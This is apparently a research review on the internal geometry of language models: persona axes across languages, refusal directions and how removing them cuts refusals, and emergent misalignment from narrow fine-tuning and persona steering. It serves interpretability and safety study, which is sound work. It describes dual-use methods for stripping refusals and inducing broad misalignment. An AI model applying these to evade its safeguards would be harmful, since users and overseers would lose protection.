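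The experiment does not show how DPO suppresses the traits. DPO may move the model further from them, or later layers may respond less to the same shift. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, since DPO was also when the model learned from preferences against harmful content. Evidence from Apertus-8B, the other model in the study, also suggests that the directions form early, since its first available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, already had usable vectors. Its chat version showed less suppression overall, although early vectors for evil had almost no effect on it. The researchers tested only the final chat version, so they could not check whether the suppression again came from DPO.

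### The Assistant axis in other languages

Lu and colleagues extracted the axis only from English answers. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure in English and 30 other languages with Qwen3-32B, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. The other languages' axes had a mean cosine similarity of 0.743 with the English axis, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

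Random variation explains little of the difference between the English and Swahili axes. Two separate extractions of the axis had a cosine similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. If the true directions were identical and the noise independent, the English and Swahili axes should have a cosine similarity of about √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93. The observed similarity is 0.378, or about 0.41 after correcting for noise.

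The differences correspond to the amount of text available in each language, which Yoo and colleagues estimated from that language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public web archive.

| Languages | Share of Common Crawl | Mean cosine with the English axis | Answers that fully played the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | above 1% | 0.846 | 82% |
| Medium-resource | 0.1% to 1% | 0.777 | 68% |
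| Low-resource | below 0.1% | 0.577 | 38% |

The last column suggests another possible cause. If a model plays roles less convincingly in Swahili, the answers left after filtering may differ from the English ones in more than language. Yoo and colleagues found the same trend when they kept all the answers, so the filter alone does not produce it. However, they used a language model for all the translations and no human speakers checked them, so poorer translations into low-resource languages could account for part of the trend.

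Chinese is an exception. It has plenty of text, but its axis had a cosine similarity of only 0.62 with the English one. The Chinese axis was also the longest, which means that the assistant and the other characters were furthest apart in Chinese. Yoo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the assistant's character in Chinese may include more rule-following, perhaps because of how Qwen's developers trained it on politically sensitive topics.

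Because of this difference in geometry, capping with the minimum that Lu and colleagues set for English would alter the model's normal answers in all 30 other languages. The default assistant lay below that minimum in every one of them. The answers would change most in languages with little text.

The choice of axis mattered less for steering. Yoo and colleagues combined harmful requests in nine languages with a jailbreak that tells the model to play an unscrupulous character. Steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis produced harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis. Axes that point in clearly different directions can therefore have similar effects on behaviour. The assistant's character seems to have a component shared by many languages and others that vary, so a single English direction can control it approximately but doesn't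 fully describe it.

### Persona space and the question of what counts as one mind

Beckmann and Butlin use persona space to ask which part of a language model would count as a single mind, if any does. One candidate is the model as it runs during a single conversation. But if its character changes completely halfway through, one could also say that the conversation contains two minds, or that each stable character is one mind that appears in many conversations.

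The last two views depend on characters having boundaries. A low-dimensional space helps by reducing a seemingly endless variety of roles to a few coordinates, but characters could still blend into one another within it. Beckmann and Butlin therefore look for regions that a model tends to enter and is hard to move out of, and they consider the default assistant the best-supported case. They describe the evidence for a low-dimensional persona space as promising but limited, because it comes mainly from Lu and colleagues' study of 275 roles in three fairly small open models.

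## Refusal: one direction or several

Steering along the Assistant axis can move a model away from its default character without determining which character replaces it. Refusal may have a similar structure, with one direction controlling whether a model refuses and others affecting the reason it gives. Refusal is easier to study than character because a judge can usually tell whether an answer is a refusal.

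### The single-direction finding

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues computed a single difference-in-means direction from harmful and harmless instructions in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it greatly reduced their refusals of harmful ones.

With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful", a reason that would suit a harmful request. One explanation is that the harmful instructions used to find the direction were also the ones the model was about to refuse. Subtracting the average activations for harmless instructions from those for harmful ones cannot separate harmfulness from refusal.

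### The same direction in fourteen languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. Removing the refusal direction found with English prompts sharply reduced refusals in the other languages, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about as well. Adding a direction from English, German or Thai prompts brought compliance with harmful requests close to zero in most languages. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel.

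Yoruba was the main exception. The three models studied most closely answered more than half of the harmful requests in Yoruba even without intervention. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced this share from 58% to 28%, whereas in most other languages the share fell to zero. The researchers therefore limit their claim to languages in which a model already refuses reliably.

One explanation for weaker refusal outside English is that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly in other languages. The silhouette score measures this separation, and is near 1 when two groups form distinct clusters and near 0 when they overlap. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English but 0.22 to 0.24 in German, Thai and Chinese. On this account, the languages share a refusal direction, but in some of them the model separates the two kinds of request less clearly along it. The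 score is an imperfect guide to refusal, though. Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, but the model refused far less often in Yoruba.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

A refusal direction shared across languages could still be specific to harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also covers other reasons for not complying. Seven of its eleven categories concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four contain requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat the model as a person.

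Within a category, directions from different samples of prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 or more. Directions from different categories were much less similar, as these figures for Gemma 2 9B show.

| Categories compared | Mean cosine | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety categories | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Two other categories | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| One of each | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.72 |

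Even these figures may overstate the similarity. The researchers computed ten of the eleven directions by subtracting an average over harmless prompts from the same pool, which gives those ten a common component regardless of the reason for refusing.

Adding any of the eleven directions at high strength made Gemma refuse nearly everything, which hid any differences between them. At three-tenths of that strength, Gemma refused 91% to 99% of harmful requests with each of the eleven. It also refused 38% to 40% of harmless requests with the four non-safety directions, compared with 56% to 82% with the safety directions.

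Much of this difference disappears after accounting for steering strength. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person had about the same effect as the crime direction when applied at twice the strength. The model then refused 100% of harmful requests with the first direction and 98% with the second, and 66% of harmless requests with both. The two directions therefore seem to produce much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but at different strengths. Comparisons with the unsteered model are less reliable, because the paper reports that it refused 50% of harmless requests, but that weakly steered models refused only 20% to 29%.

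The directions did change the wording of refusals. A language model sorted Gemma's steered refusals by the reason given. With the direction from requests that treat the model as a person, every refusal cited the model's limitations, such as having no body. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of refusals cited an unclear request, and with several safety directions, every refusal cited harm or ethics. The pattern was weaker in the other two models. In Llama 3 8B, nine of the eleven directions mostly produced refusals on safety grounds.

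These differences might come from the topics of the prompts instead of the reasons for refusing. To check, the researchers rewrote the prompts in a category to keep their topic but invite another kind of refusal, then computed a new direction from them. In the clearest case, the new direction raised the number of refusals citing the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites shifted the reasons only slightly, from 26 refusals on safety grounds to between 30 and 33, and two had no effect. These results modestly support the claim that the directions mainly reflect reasons.

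Removing a direction had much less uniform effects than adding one. On Gemma, removing any one of the eleven stopped at most 14% of refusals, so these directions were sufficient for refusal but not necessary. Removing another direction, also derived from safety prompts, stopped many more of Gemma's refusals, leaving refusal rates of 0% to 15% in the safety categories but 34% to 45% in the other four.

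### Shared features

To see what the eleven directions have in common, the researchers broke them into sparse autoencoder features. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. The average of the ten highest-ranked features' directions was enough to make a model refuse, while random features had much weaker effects. Some top features recurred across categories, while others, such as one for requests to transcribe audio, appeared in only one or a few.

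The paper describes a core of shared features and a tail of specialised ones, and puts the core at 878 to 893 of the 1,000 highest-ranked features in each category, depending on the layer. This cannot be right, because a core shared by all the categories can't be larger than the overlap between any two of them, and the paper's tables list some pairs that share only 731 to 787. Even 731 is far more than the 61 or so that two random lists of 1,000 would share if drawn from the same 16,384 features. But nearly all the categories used harmless prompts from the same pool, which would make their lists more alike.

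The labels for the features are also uncertain. A language model labeled one shared feature as harmful public messages when given examples from all the categories, but as unsupported media when given only requests beyond the studied model's abilities. The feature might represent something common to both, such as a request the model should decline, or it might combine unrelated patterns.

### Cones and independent directions

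Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. Each region is a cone, consisting of all the combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

where the b's are perpendicular unit vectors. All the models they tested had such cones with up to five dimensions, although more of the directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen 2.5 models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones.

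A model can have a multi-dimensional cone of refusal directions even if its decision to refuse depends on a single number. Suppose a model computes z = x₁ + x₂ from two activation coordinates and refuses when z is above 6. A harmful request gives (4, 4), so z is 8 and the model refuses. Removing either coordinate lowers z to 4, and the model complies. A harmless request gives (1, 1), so z is 2 and the model complies. Adding 5 to either coordinate raises z to 7, and the model refuses. Each coordinate direction is therefore sufficient and necessary for refusal in this example, as is every direction between them, and together these directions form a two-dimensional cone.

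A further experiment gives better evidence for separate mechanisms. Two directions can be perpendicular at one layer and still interact, because later layers are nonlinear. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore looked for representationally independent directions, where removing either one does not change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer.

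The researchers found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another, and removing any of them reduced refusals. The difference-in-means direction therefore cannot be the only route to refusal, because if it were, removing an independent direction should have had no effect. However, the effect weakened with each new direction, and the researchers checked independence only at the last token of the prompt. They also optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, so the search may have missed other mechanisms.

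### Harmfulness and refusal

Refusal can be divided into recognising harm and declining to help. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions, including some harmful ones that a model accepted and some harmless ones that it refused. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the last formatting token after the instruction clustered by whether the model would refuse.

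Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless instructions. To distinguish the two, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "No" or "Certainly". For harmless instructions, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

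The second result is less informative than it looks. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about the work, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out that "No" is not a refusal to answer. The refusal direction may favour negative words in general, which would keep the answer at "No" whatever the model's judgement of harm. The researchers replied that the direction mostly elicits refusal words and may not represent the idea of declining. The result for the harmfulness direction is stronger, because a direction that only triggered refusals should not produce "Certainly".

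The post also reports that harmfulness directions vary more across types of risk than refusal directions do. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions hardly changed the harmfulness signal. Both results are consistent with several representations of harm leading to a common refusal signal.

Data from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* complicate this. If harmfulness and refusal each added a fixed vector to the activations, refused requests should differ from answered ones in the same direction whether the requests were harmful or harmless. At one layer of Gemma, the direction for harmful requests and the direction for harmless ones had a cosine similarity of about 0.28. Repeated samples of the same direction had similarities of 0.86 for harmful requests and 0.77 for harmless ones, so noise explains little of the mismatch. Harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses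 tend to have unusual wording, which could explain part of the mismatch. But the result suggests that refusing a harmless request looks quite different inside the model from refusing a harmful one, at least at this layer.

### What the refusal decision depends on

Recognising harm is also different from making a moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested which of the two affects refusal in the chat model OLMo-3-7B, using 42 pairs of closely matched requests that led to opposite moral judgements. Copying activations from one request in a pair to the other shifted both the model's judgement and its tendency to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part of the activations along a few directions that carry moral content, and measured how much of the full shift remained.

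| Moral directions copied | Shift in moral judgement | Shift in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Adding more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement but not on refusal. Copying a single harmfulness direction produced 33% of the shift in refusal, more than all 16 moral directions did. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on a narrow harm signal and on other information outside the moral directions. However, the sample is small, and a confidence interval for the overall difference between judgement and refusal includes zero.

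In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, copying moral content produced 85% of the shift in refusal and 79% of the shift in judgement, so its refusals depend on moral content much more broadly. Removing refusal from Llama also lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while OLMo's accuracy barely changed. Results for Qwen 2.5 7B were inconclusive. Even if models share a simple control for refusal, its inputs can vary between models.

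Reblitz-Richardson also finds that OLMo's refusal direction mostly emerges during post-training. A direction computed the same way from the base model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the chat model's. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found that Gemma's main persona directions were nearly the same before and after post-training. Base models still refuse, however. Kissane and colleagues (2024), cited in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that they often do and that chat models' refusal directions also work in them.

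The number of dimensions researchers find depends partly on the token at which they look for a decision. Activations in the four models effectively varied along more than 30 dimensions at tokens in the request but only 9 to 15 just before the reply began, so almost any behaviour may look low-dimensional at that later point.

### One switch with many inputs

These findings are compatible if many reasons for refusing feed one internal switch. Suppose a model refuses when its activation extends far enough along a unit vector s. Each kind of refusal has its own direction,

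rᵢ = cᵢs + dᵢ

where cᵢ is the part along the switch and dᵢ, perpendicular to s, carries the reason or the style. Adding αrᵢ moves the switch by αcᵢ, so directions that differ greatly can have the same effect on the refusal rate.

For example, let the switch direction be s = (1, 0, 0), a safety direction be (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a capability direction be (0.4, 0, 0.92). The safety and capability directions have a cosine similarity of 0.32. Adding 30 times the safety direction gives (24, 18, 0), and adding 60 times the capability direction gives about (24, 0, 55). Both move the switch by 24, but they change the other coordinates differently. Similarly, one direction in Gemma needed twice the strength of another to produce the same refusal rates, with different wording.

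A shared switch makes different predictions from a truly one-dimensional behaviour and from entirely separate mechanisms:

| Measurement | One dimension | Many inputs, one switch | Separate mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for different reasons | the same at every layer | different, with a common component at the switch | different, with no common component |
| Refusal rates as steering gets stronger | the same curve | the same curve after rescaling the strength | different curves |
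| Adding a direction while holding the switch fixed | no effect | changes only the reason or style | still changes the refusal rate |
| Removing the switch's direction | stops all refusals | stops all refusals | stops only some |

The low similarities between categories rule out a single dimension at the layer where the researchers measured them. Finding a switch would require following the directions through the network to see whether they acquire a common component. *HARC* (2026) does this for harmfulness and refusal, and finds that their similarity changes with depth and that they diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A comparison at one layer can therefore miss a connection at another.

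The most direct test would be to hold the switch fixed, which would separate a direction's effect through the switch from its other effects. Wollschläger and colleagues came close to this with their independent directions. Removing those directions reduced refusals but left the difference-in-means direction largely unchanged, so if there is a single switch, it must be something other than the difference-in-means direction.

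Experiments that remove directions also provide evidence against a single direction controlling every kind of refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues told two chat models, Llama and Qwen, to decline every request, then removed directions derived from safety refusals. This stopped safety refusals, but the models still declined most requests when told to decline everything. Removing directions derived from general refusals did not stop Llama from refusing, and it made Qwen's text incoherent. However, the researchers took those directions from the last token of finished answers, which may be a poor place to find the decision to refuse.

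This and the non-safety refusals that persisted in Gemma suggest that a shared switch, if it exists, mainly controls safety refusals. When a model refuses because a request is beyond its abilities or because it was told to refuse everything, the similar wording probably comes at least partly from other mechanisms.

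## Narrow fine-tuning that changes a model's whole character

Fine-tuning a language model on bad examples from one domain can make it behave badly in unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes. It did so in about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions and 6% of its answers to a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so it depends on what the examples imply about their author as well as on the code. One explanation is that the narrow training changes an internal variable that affects answers in every domain, such as the kind of character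 the model is playing.

### Rank-1 adapters and similar directions

Very small updates can produce the effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced it with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter and released training sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless extreme-sports advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the result on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a rank-1 adapter trained on the financial advice.

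*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) then compared misaligned models. Nadaf (2026) summarises the results in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The models' difference-in-means directions for misalignment had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment. However, all these models were low-rank fine-tunes of the same chat model, so the similarity could reflect their common starting point.

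A low-rank adapter may even encourage the effect. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code with adapters of different ranks. The model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, compared with 0.1% after full fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn a specialised way of writing insecure code, so it draws on a bad character that the model can already represent.

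This explanation fits only some of their results. Smaller Qwen models showed little misalignment at any rank. The rank-64 adapters also learned the training data better than the rank-1 adapters, so rank was not the only difference. After training on bad medical advice, the 32B model gave misaligned answers about as often with full fine-tuning (22%) as with a rank-32 adapter (25%). A low-rank adapter is therefore enough to produce emergent misalignment, but full fine-tuning can produce it too.

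### A subspace found before fine-tuning

Soligo and colleagues found their direction in models that were already misaligned. Nadaf looked for a structure shared across four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. In each domain, the model answered twelve prompts under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then ran each answer through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as careful. The answer's words were identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the system prompt's description of the writer.

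Nadaf averaged each difference over the answer's tokens at 24 middle layers. This gave 288 difference vectors per domain, and singular value decomposition reduced them to the four strongest directions. To compare two domains, let the columns of U₁ and U₂ be perpendicular unit vectors that span their subspaces, each with k dimensions:

overlap = (sum of the squared entries of U₁ᵀU₂) / k

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. For example, in three dimensions, the xy-plane and the xz-plane share the x-axis and are otherwise perpendicular, so their overlap is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

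The persona subspaces from the four domains had an average overlap of 0.513, which is 657 times the value for random subspaces. Random directions in 5,120 dimensions hardly overlap, so even a modest overlap would give a large ratio. Subspaces for writing style, which Nadaf extracted with contrasts such as formal and casual, overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801. The persona directions common to all the domains had an overlap of only 0.182 with the corresponding style directions, so the persona subspace has a stylistic component but is mostly made up of something other than style.

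### Removing and adding the subspace

For the main experiments, Nadaf extracted a separate subspace of up to four directions at each of three layers. If the columns of Q are these directions, the removal is

h′ = h − QQᵀh

which is directional ablation extended to several directions. Nadaf applied it to every activation at those layers while fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice, then switched it off for testing. The table shows how often a judge model rated answers to unrelated questions as misaligned, and how often the model gave the kind of bad financial advice it was trained on.

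| Training | Misaligned on unrelated questions | Bad advice in the trained domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| Persona subspace, minus its assistant component, removed from activations | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Removing the subspace prevented broad misalignment completely, but the model did not learn the narrow behaviour either, so the experiment does not show that one can block the generalisation while keeping the narrow behaviour. Nadaf acknowledges that the removal may have taken away the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. The model might also have learned to give bad advice in a way that worked only while the removal was active.

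The random control is weaker than it looks. It removed the same number of directions, but a random subspace contains very little of a typical activation, whereas the model measurably uses the persona subspace. Removing another heavily used subspace might also have disrupted the training.

The persona subspace had a mean cosine similarity of 0.565 with the Assistant axis, so removing it might have worked by disturbing the assistant character in general. To test this, Nadaf removed the subspace's component along the Assistant axis and repeated the experiment (fourth row). Misalignment stayed at zero, so the overlap does not explain the result. The experiment does not show whether post-training created or strengthened the subspace, because Nadaf extracted it only from the chat model.

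Adding the subspace to the original model had the opposite effect. Nadaf used only the strongest direction û at each of the three layers:

h′ = h + αsû

where s is the typical length of an activation at that layer. As α rose from 0.1 to 0.3 in steps of 0.05, the share of misaligned answers went from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. Random vectors of the same length produced no misalignment in this range. At α = 0.5, fewer than 5% of the answers were coherent. One direction per layer was thus sufficient to make the model broadly misaligned without any training. Since the direction came from descriptions of a reckless writer, this is much like steering with a persona vector.

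The subspace mattered less once misalignment had formed. Removing it from an already misaligned model lowered the misalignment rate only from 27.9% to 17.7%. The remaining misalignment may depend on other directions, or removing the subspace at three layers may be too weak to stop it.

Pushing activations away from a persona direction during training can increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a multiple of such a direction while fully fine-tuning models on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 24% to 50% in a 7B model and from 19% to 28% in a 32B model, probably because training compensated for the push. Chen and colleagues' preventive method instead adds the unwanted vector during training.

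### Why the same projection did nothing to the weight gradient

Nadaf also tried to keep the weights from writing along the persona subspace. In a LoRA update BA, the columns of B determine which directions the update can add to the activations. With g as the gradient for B, and U containing the persona directions from all three layers, the filtered gradient was

g′ = g − UUᵀg

For these runs, Nadaf trained only the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream.

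| Gradient used for training | Misaligned on unrelated questions | Bad advice in the trained domain |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Persona subspace removed | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| Only the persona subspace kept | 11.5% | 50.7% |

Removing the subspace from the activations had prevented misalignment entirely, but removing it from the gradient changed nothing. A small example shows how both can be true. Let the persona direction be p = (0, 0, 1), and suppose training makes an early matrix add b = (0, 1, 0). A later layer, which training doesn't change, adds twice the second coordinate to the third. An activation of (1, 0, 0) then becomes (1, 1, 0) after the early matrix and (1, 1, 2) after the later layer, and the large third coordinate makes the model behave badly.

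Filtering p out of the gradient has no effect here, because b has no component along p. Removing p from the activations after the later layer does stop the bad behaviour, because it turns (1, 1, 2) back into (1, 1, 0). The trained weights never write along the persona direction themselves, but they cause an unchanged part of the network to do so.

The weight change could also have many more dimensions than the activation shift. Matrices throughout the network could each learn several vectors, and later layers could partly convert all of them into p. The update would then have a high rank, even though the behaviour depended on a single coordinate of the activations. Blocking a few of these vectors would have little effect, because training could use the others.

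The null result indicates that the weights can produce misalignment by writing in directions outside the persona subspace. Other measurements support this. Nadaf reports that in Soligo and colleagues' work, the vector that a rank-1 adapter wrote had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction in the activations. In the misaligned models that Turner and colleagues released, the persona component made up 0.3% of the weight change by squared size, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. The null result does not prove that the weight change needs many dimensions, and the success of rank-1 adapters shows that it need not.

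Drake and Eberstadt found that when they trained a model on insecure code with low-rank updates, the share of the update's squared size along their persona direction was 3.7 times what chance would predict. That share is still less than 0.1%, because the direction is one of about 5,000.

The third row of the table shows that updates restricted to the persona subspace, which has at most twelve directions, still produced some misalignment, though Nadaf did not compare them with updates restricted to twelve random directions. The subspace seems to be one of several routes by which training can change the model's character.

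These fine-tunes may also share a small set of directions in their weight updates. Nadaf combined the strongest output directions of three published adapters into an eight-dimensional subspace and blocked a new fine-tune from writing to it. This reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers 3.6 times as much as blocking a random subspace did. But the share of its generated answers that were misaligned fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. Nobody has measured how much these eight directions overlap with the persona subspace.

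### The effect of answer length

Some findings about how easily fine-tuning adds or removes misalignment may depend on superficial properties of the training data. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers, which GPT-4o had written, were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

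They go further in their abstract and say that rapid realignment itself largely disappeared, but the results they describe mainly show that the realigned model lost its resistance to further bad training. Either way, an adapter trained on two sets of answers can learn any consistent difference between them, and a difference-in-means direction can pick up a difference in length in the same way. Nadaf's extraction avoids this problem because it gives the model the same answer under both descriptions of the writer.

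Turner and colleagues had reported that a rank-1 adapter suddenly changed direction during training. Rao and colleagues also looked for this change. They saw one such turn, around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with a change in behaviour, and they saw no similar pattern in later phases.

Emergent misalignment is less reliable than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), cited by Nadaf, found it consistently in only two of twelve open models. In Nadaf's runs, models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those fine-tuned on the supposedly harmless educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The removal experiments used models trained on openly bad advice, which produces a much stronger effect.

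### Shared attention heads and disputed directions

Two models with similar activation directions may still use different internal parts. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested whether this was true of three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They compared attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each bring in information from earlier tokens in their own way. They copied the output of one head at a time from a misaligned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activations towards the misalignment direction.

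Three heads were among the top five in all three models. If each model's top five were chosen at random from the 368 candidates, the expected number of shared heads would be about 0.001. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model.

| Share of misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
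| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads in the same layers replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The outputs of the three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Copying them from one misaligned model into another restored 59% to 119% of their usual effect on which of two prepared answers the model preferred.

These heads may only pass on a change that begins in earlier layers, since their outputs depend on those layers. The final test used only nine prompts, and the medical model generated all the answers used to find the directions. The three models had the same starting weights, so the study cannot show whether separately pretrained models would develop a similar mechanism.

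Researchers disagree about whether misaligned models share a misalignment direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found no general direction that transfers between misaligned models, and they argue that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that changing single sparse autoencoder features could misalign four open models or bring misaligned ones almost back to normal. The two results are compatible if each model has directions that control its behaviour but do not work in other models.

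Part of the dispute may come from how researchers measure similarity. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated vectors look alike. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this by whitening, which rescales activations so that ordinary variation is equal in every direction. This lowered the cosine similarity between their financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. After whitening, the most similar pair was code and medical, at 0.27, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for repeated training runs on the same code.

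Removal experiments gave similar results. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing the code direction from it had no such effect. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the misaligned persona is a partly shared subspace in which each kind of training data corresponds to a largely separate direction.

### How far the training carries over

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning of two 32B Qwen models shifted their activations in related ways on training prompts and unrelated test prompts, but not all along one line. Fine-tuning therefore did not simply add the same vector to every activation. They recorded activations before and after fine-tuning, then tried to reconstruct each test prompt's shift from the principal components of the training prompts' shifts. With 128 components,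 the reconstructions had cosine similarities of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the real shifts. Using fewer components gave worse results at the last prompt token.

The similarity depended on how the original model had represented the prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of each test prompt's activation lay in the subspace of the training prompts' activations before fine-tuning. At the last prompt token in layer 32, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how well they could reconstruct the shifts, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. It explained much less in the last layer (26%) and when they averaged over all the prompt's tokens.

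This study compared shifts in activations, which need not match changes in behaviour. Li and colleagues measured behaviour. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, they found that prompts whose original representations were closer to the average of the training data produced more harmful answers after fine-tuning (mean rank correlation −0.73).

A very small update can still produce such uneven effects. A rank-1 adapter adds (a·x)b to a matrix's output, where x is the input activation. The shift is therefore larger for prompts whose activations have a larger component along a, which is often true of prompts similar to the training data. Later layers can spread these unequal shifts, so that the final activations change along far more directions than the rank of the update. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that ten components contained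 60% to 70% of the misalignment information in the activations of vision-language models. That figure describes how widely the effects of training spread, and does not show how many weight directions are needed to cause them.

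## How few trained numbers are enough

Even a rank-1 adapter can have about 3 million trainable numbers. Researchers have tested how small this count can get before training stops working. They began by training small networks in random subspaces and have since trained adapters with 13 or fewer trainable numbers. Most of the recent experiments are on mathematics, so they help test whether only superficial behaviours fit into small updates.

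### Intrinsic dimension

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, start from a toy problem with 1,000 weights. The first hundred must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. The weights can move in 990 independent directions and still meet these ten requirements. The intrinsic dimension is the number of weights minus the dimension of the set of solutions, so here it is 1,000 − 990 = 10.

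Nobody can count the requirements of a real network in this way, so Li and colleagues estimate them by training in a random subspace:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ contains the D starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z contains the d numbers that training adjusts. The researchers repeat the training with increasingly large values of d until the network performs well enough.

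Suppose three weights must sum to 6, θ₀ is (1, 0, 2), and P has the single column (1, −1, 3). The weights then sum to 3 + 3z, so z = 1 solves the problem with (2, −1, 5). Almost any other random column would also work. If the first weight also had to equal 4, z would have to be 3, but the weights would then sum to 12, so one trained number would not be enough. With two random columns, two trained numbers would almost always be enough.

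A network with 199,210 weights that classifies handwritten digits reached 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training when only 750 numbers were trained. This minimum is called the network's intrinsic dimension. It varied by a factor of only 1.33 across 20 such networks whose weight counts varied by a factor of 24, so the extra weights mostly added more ways of solving the same problem.

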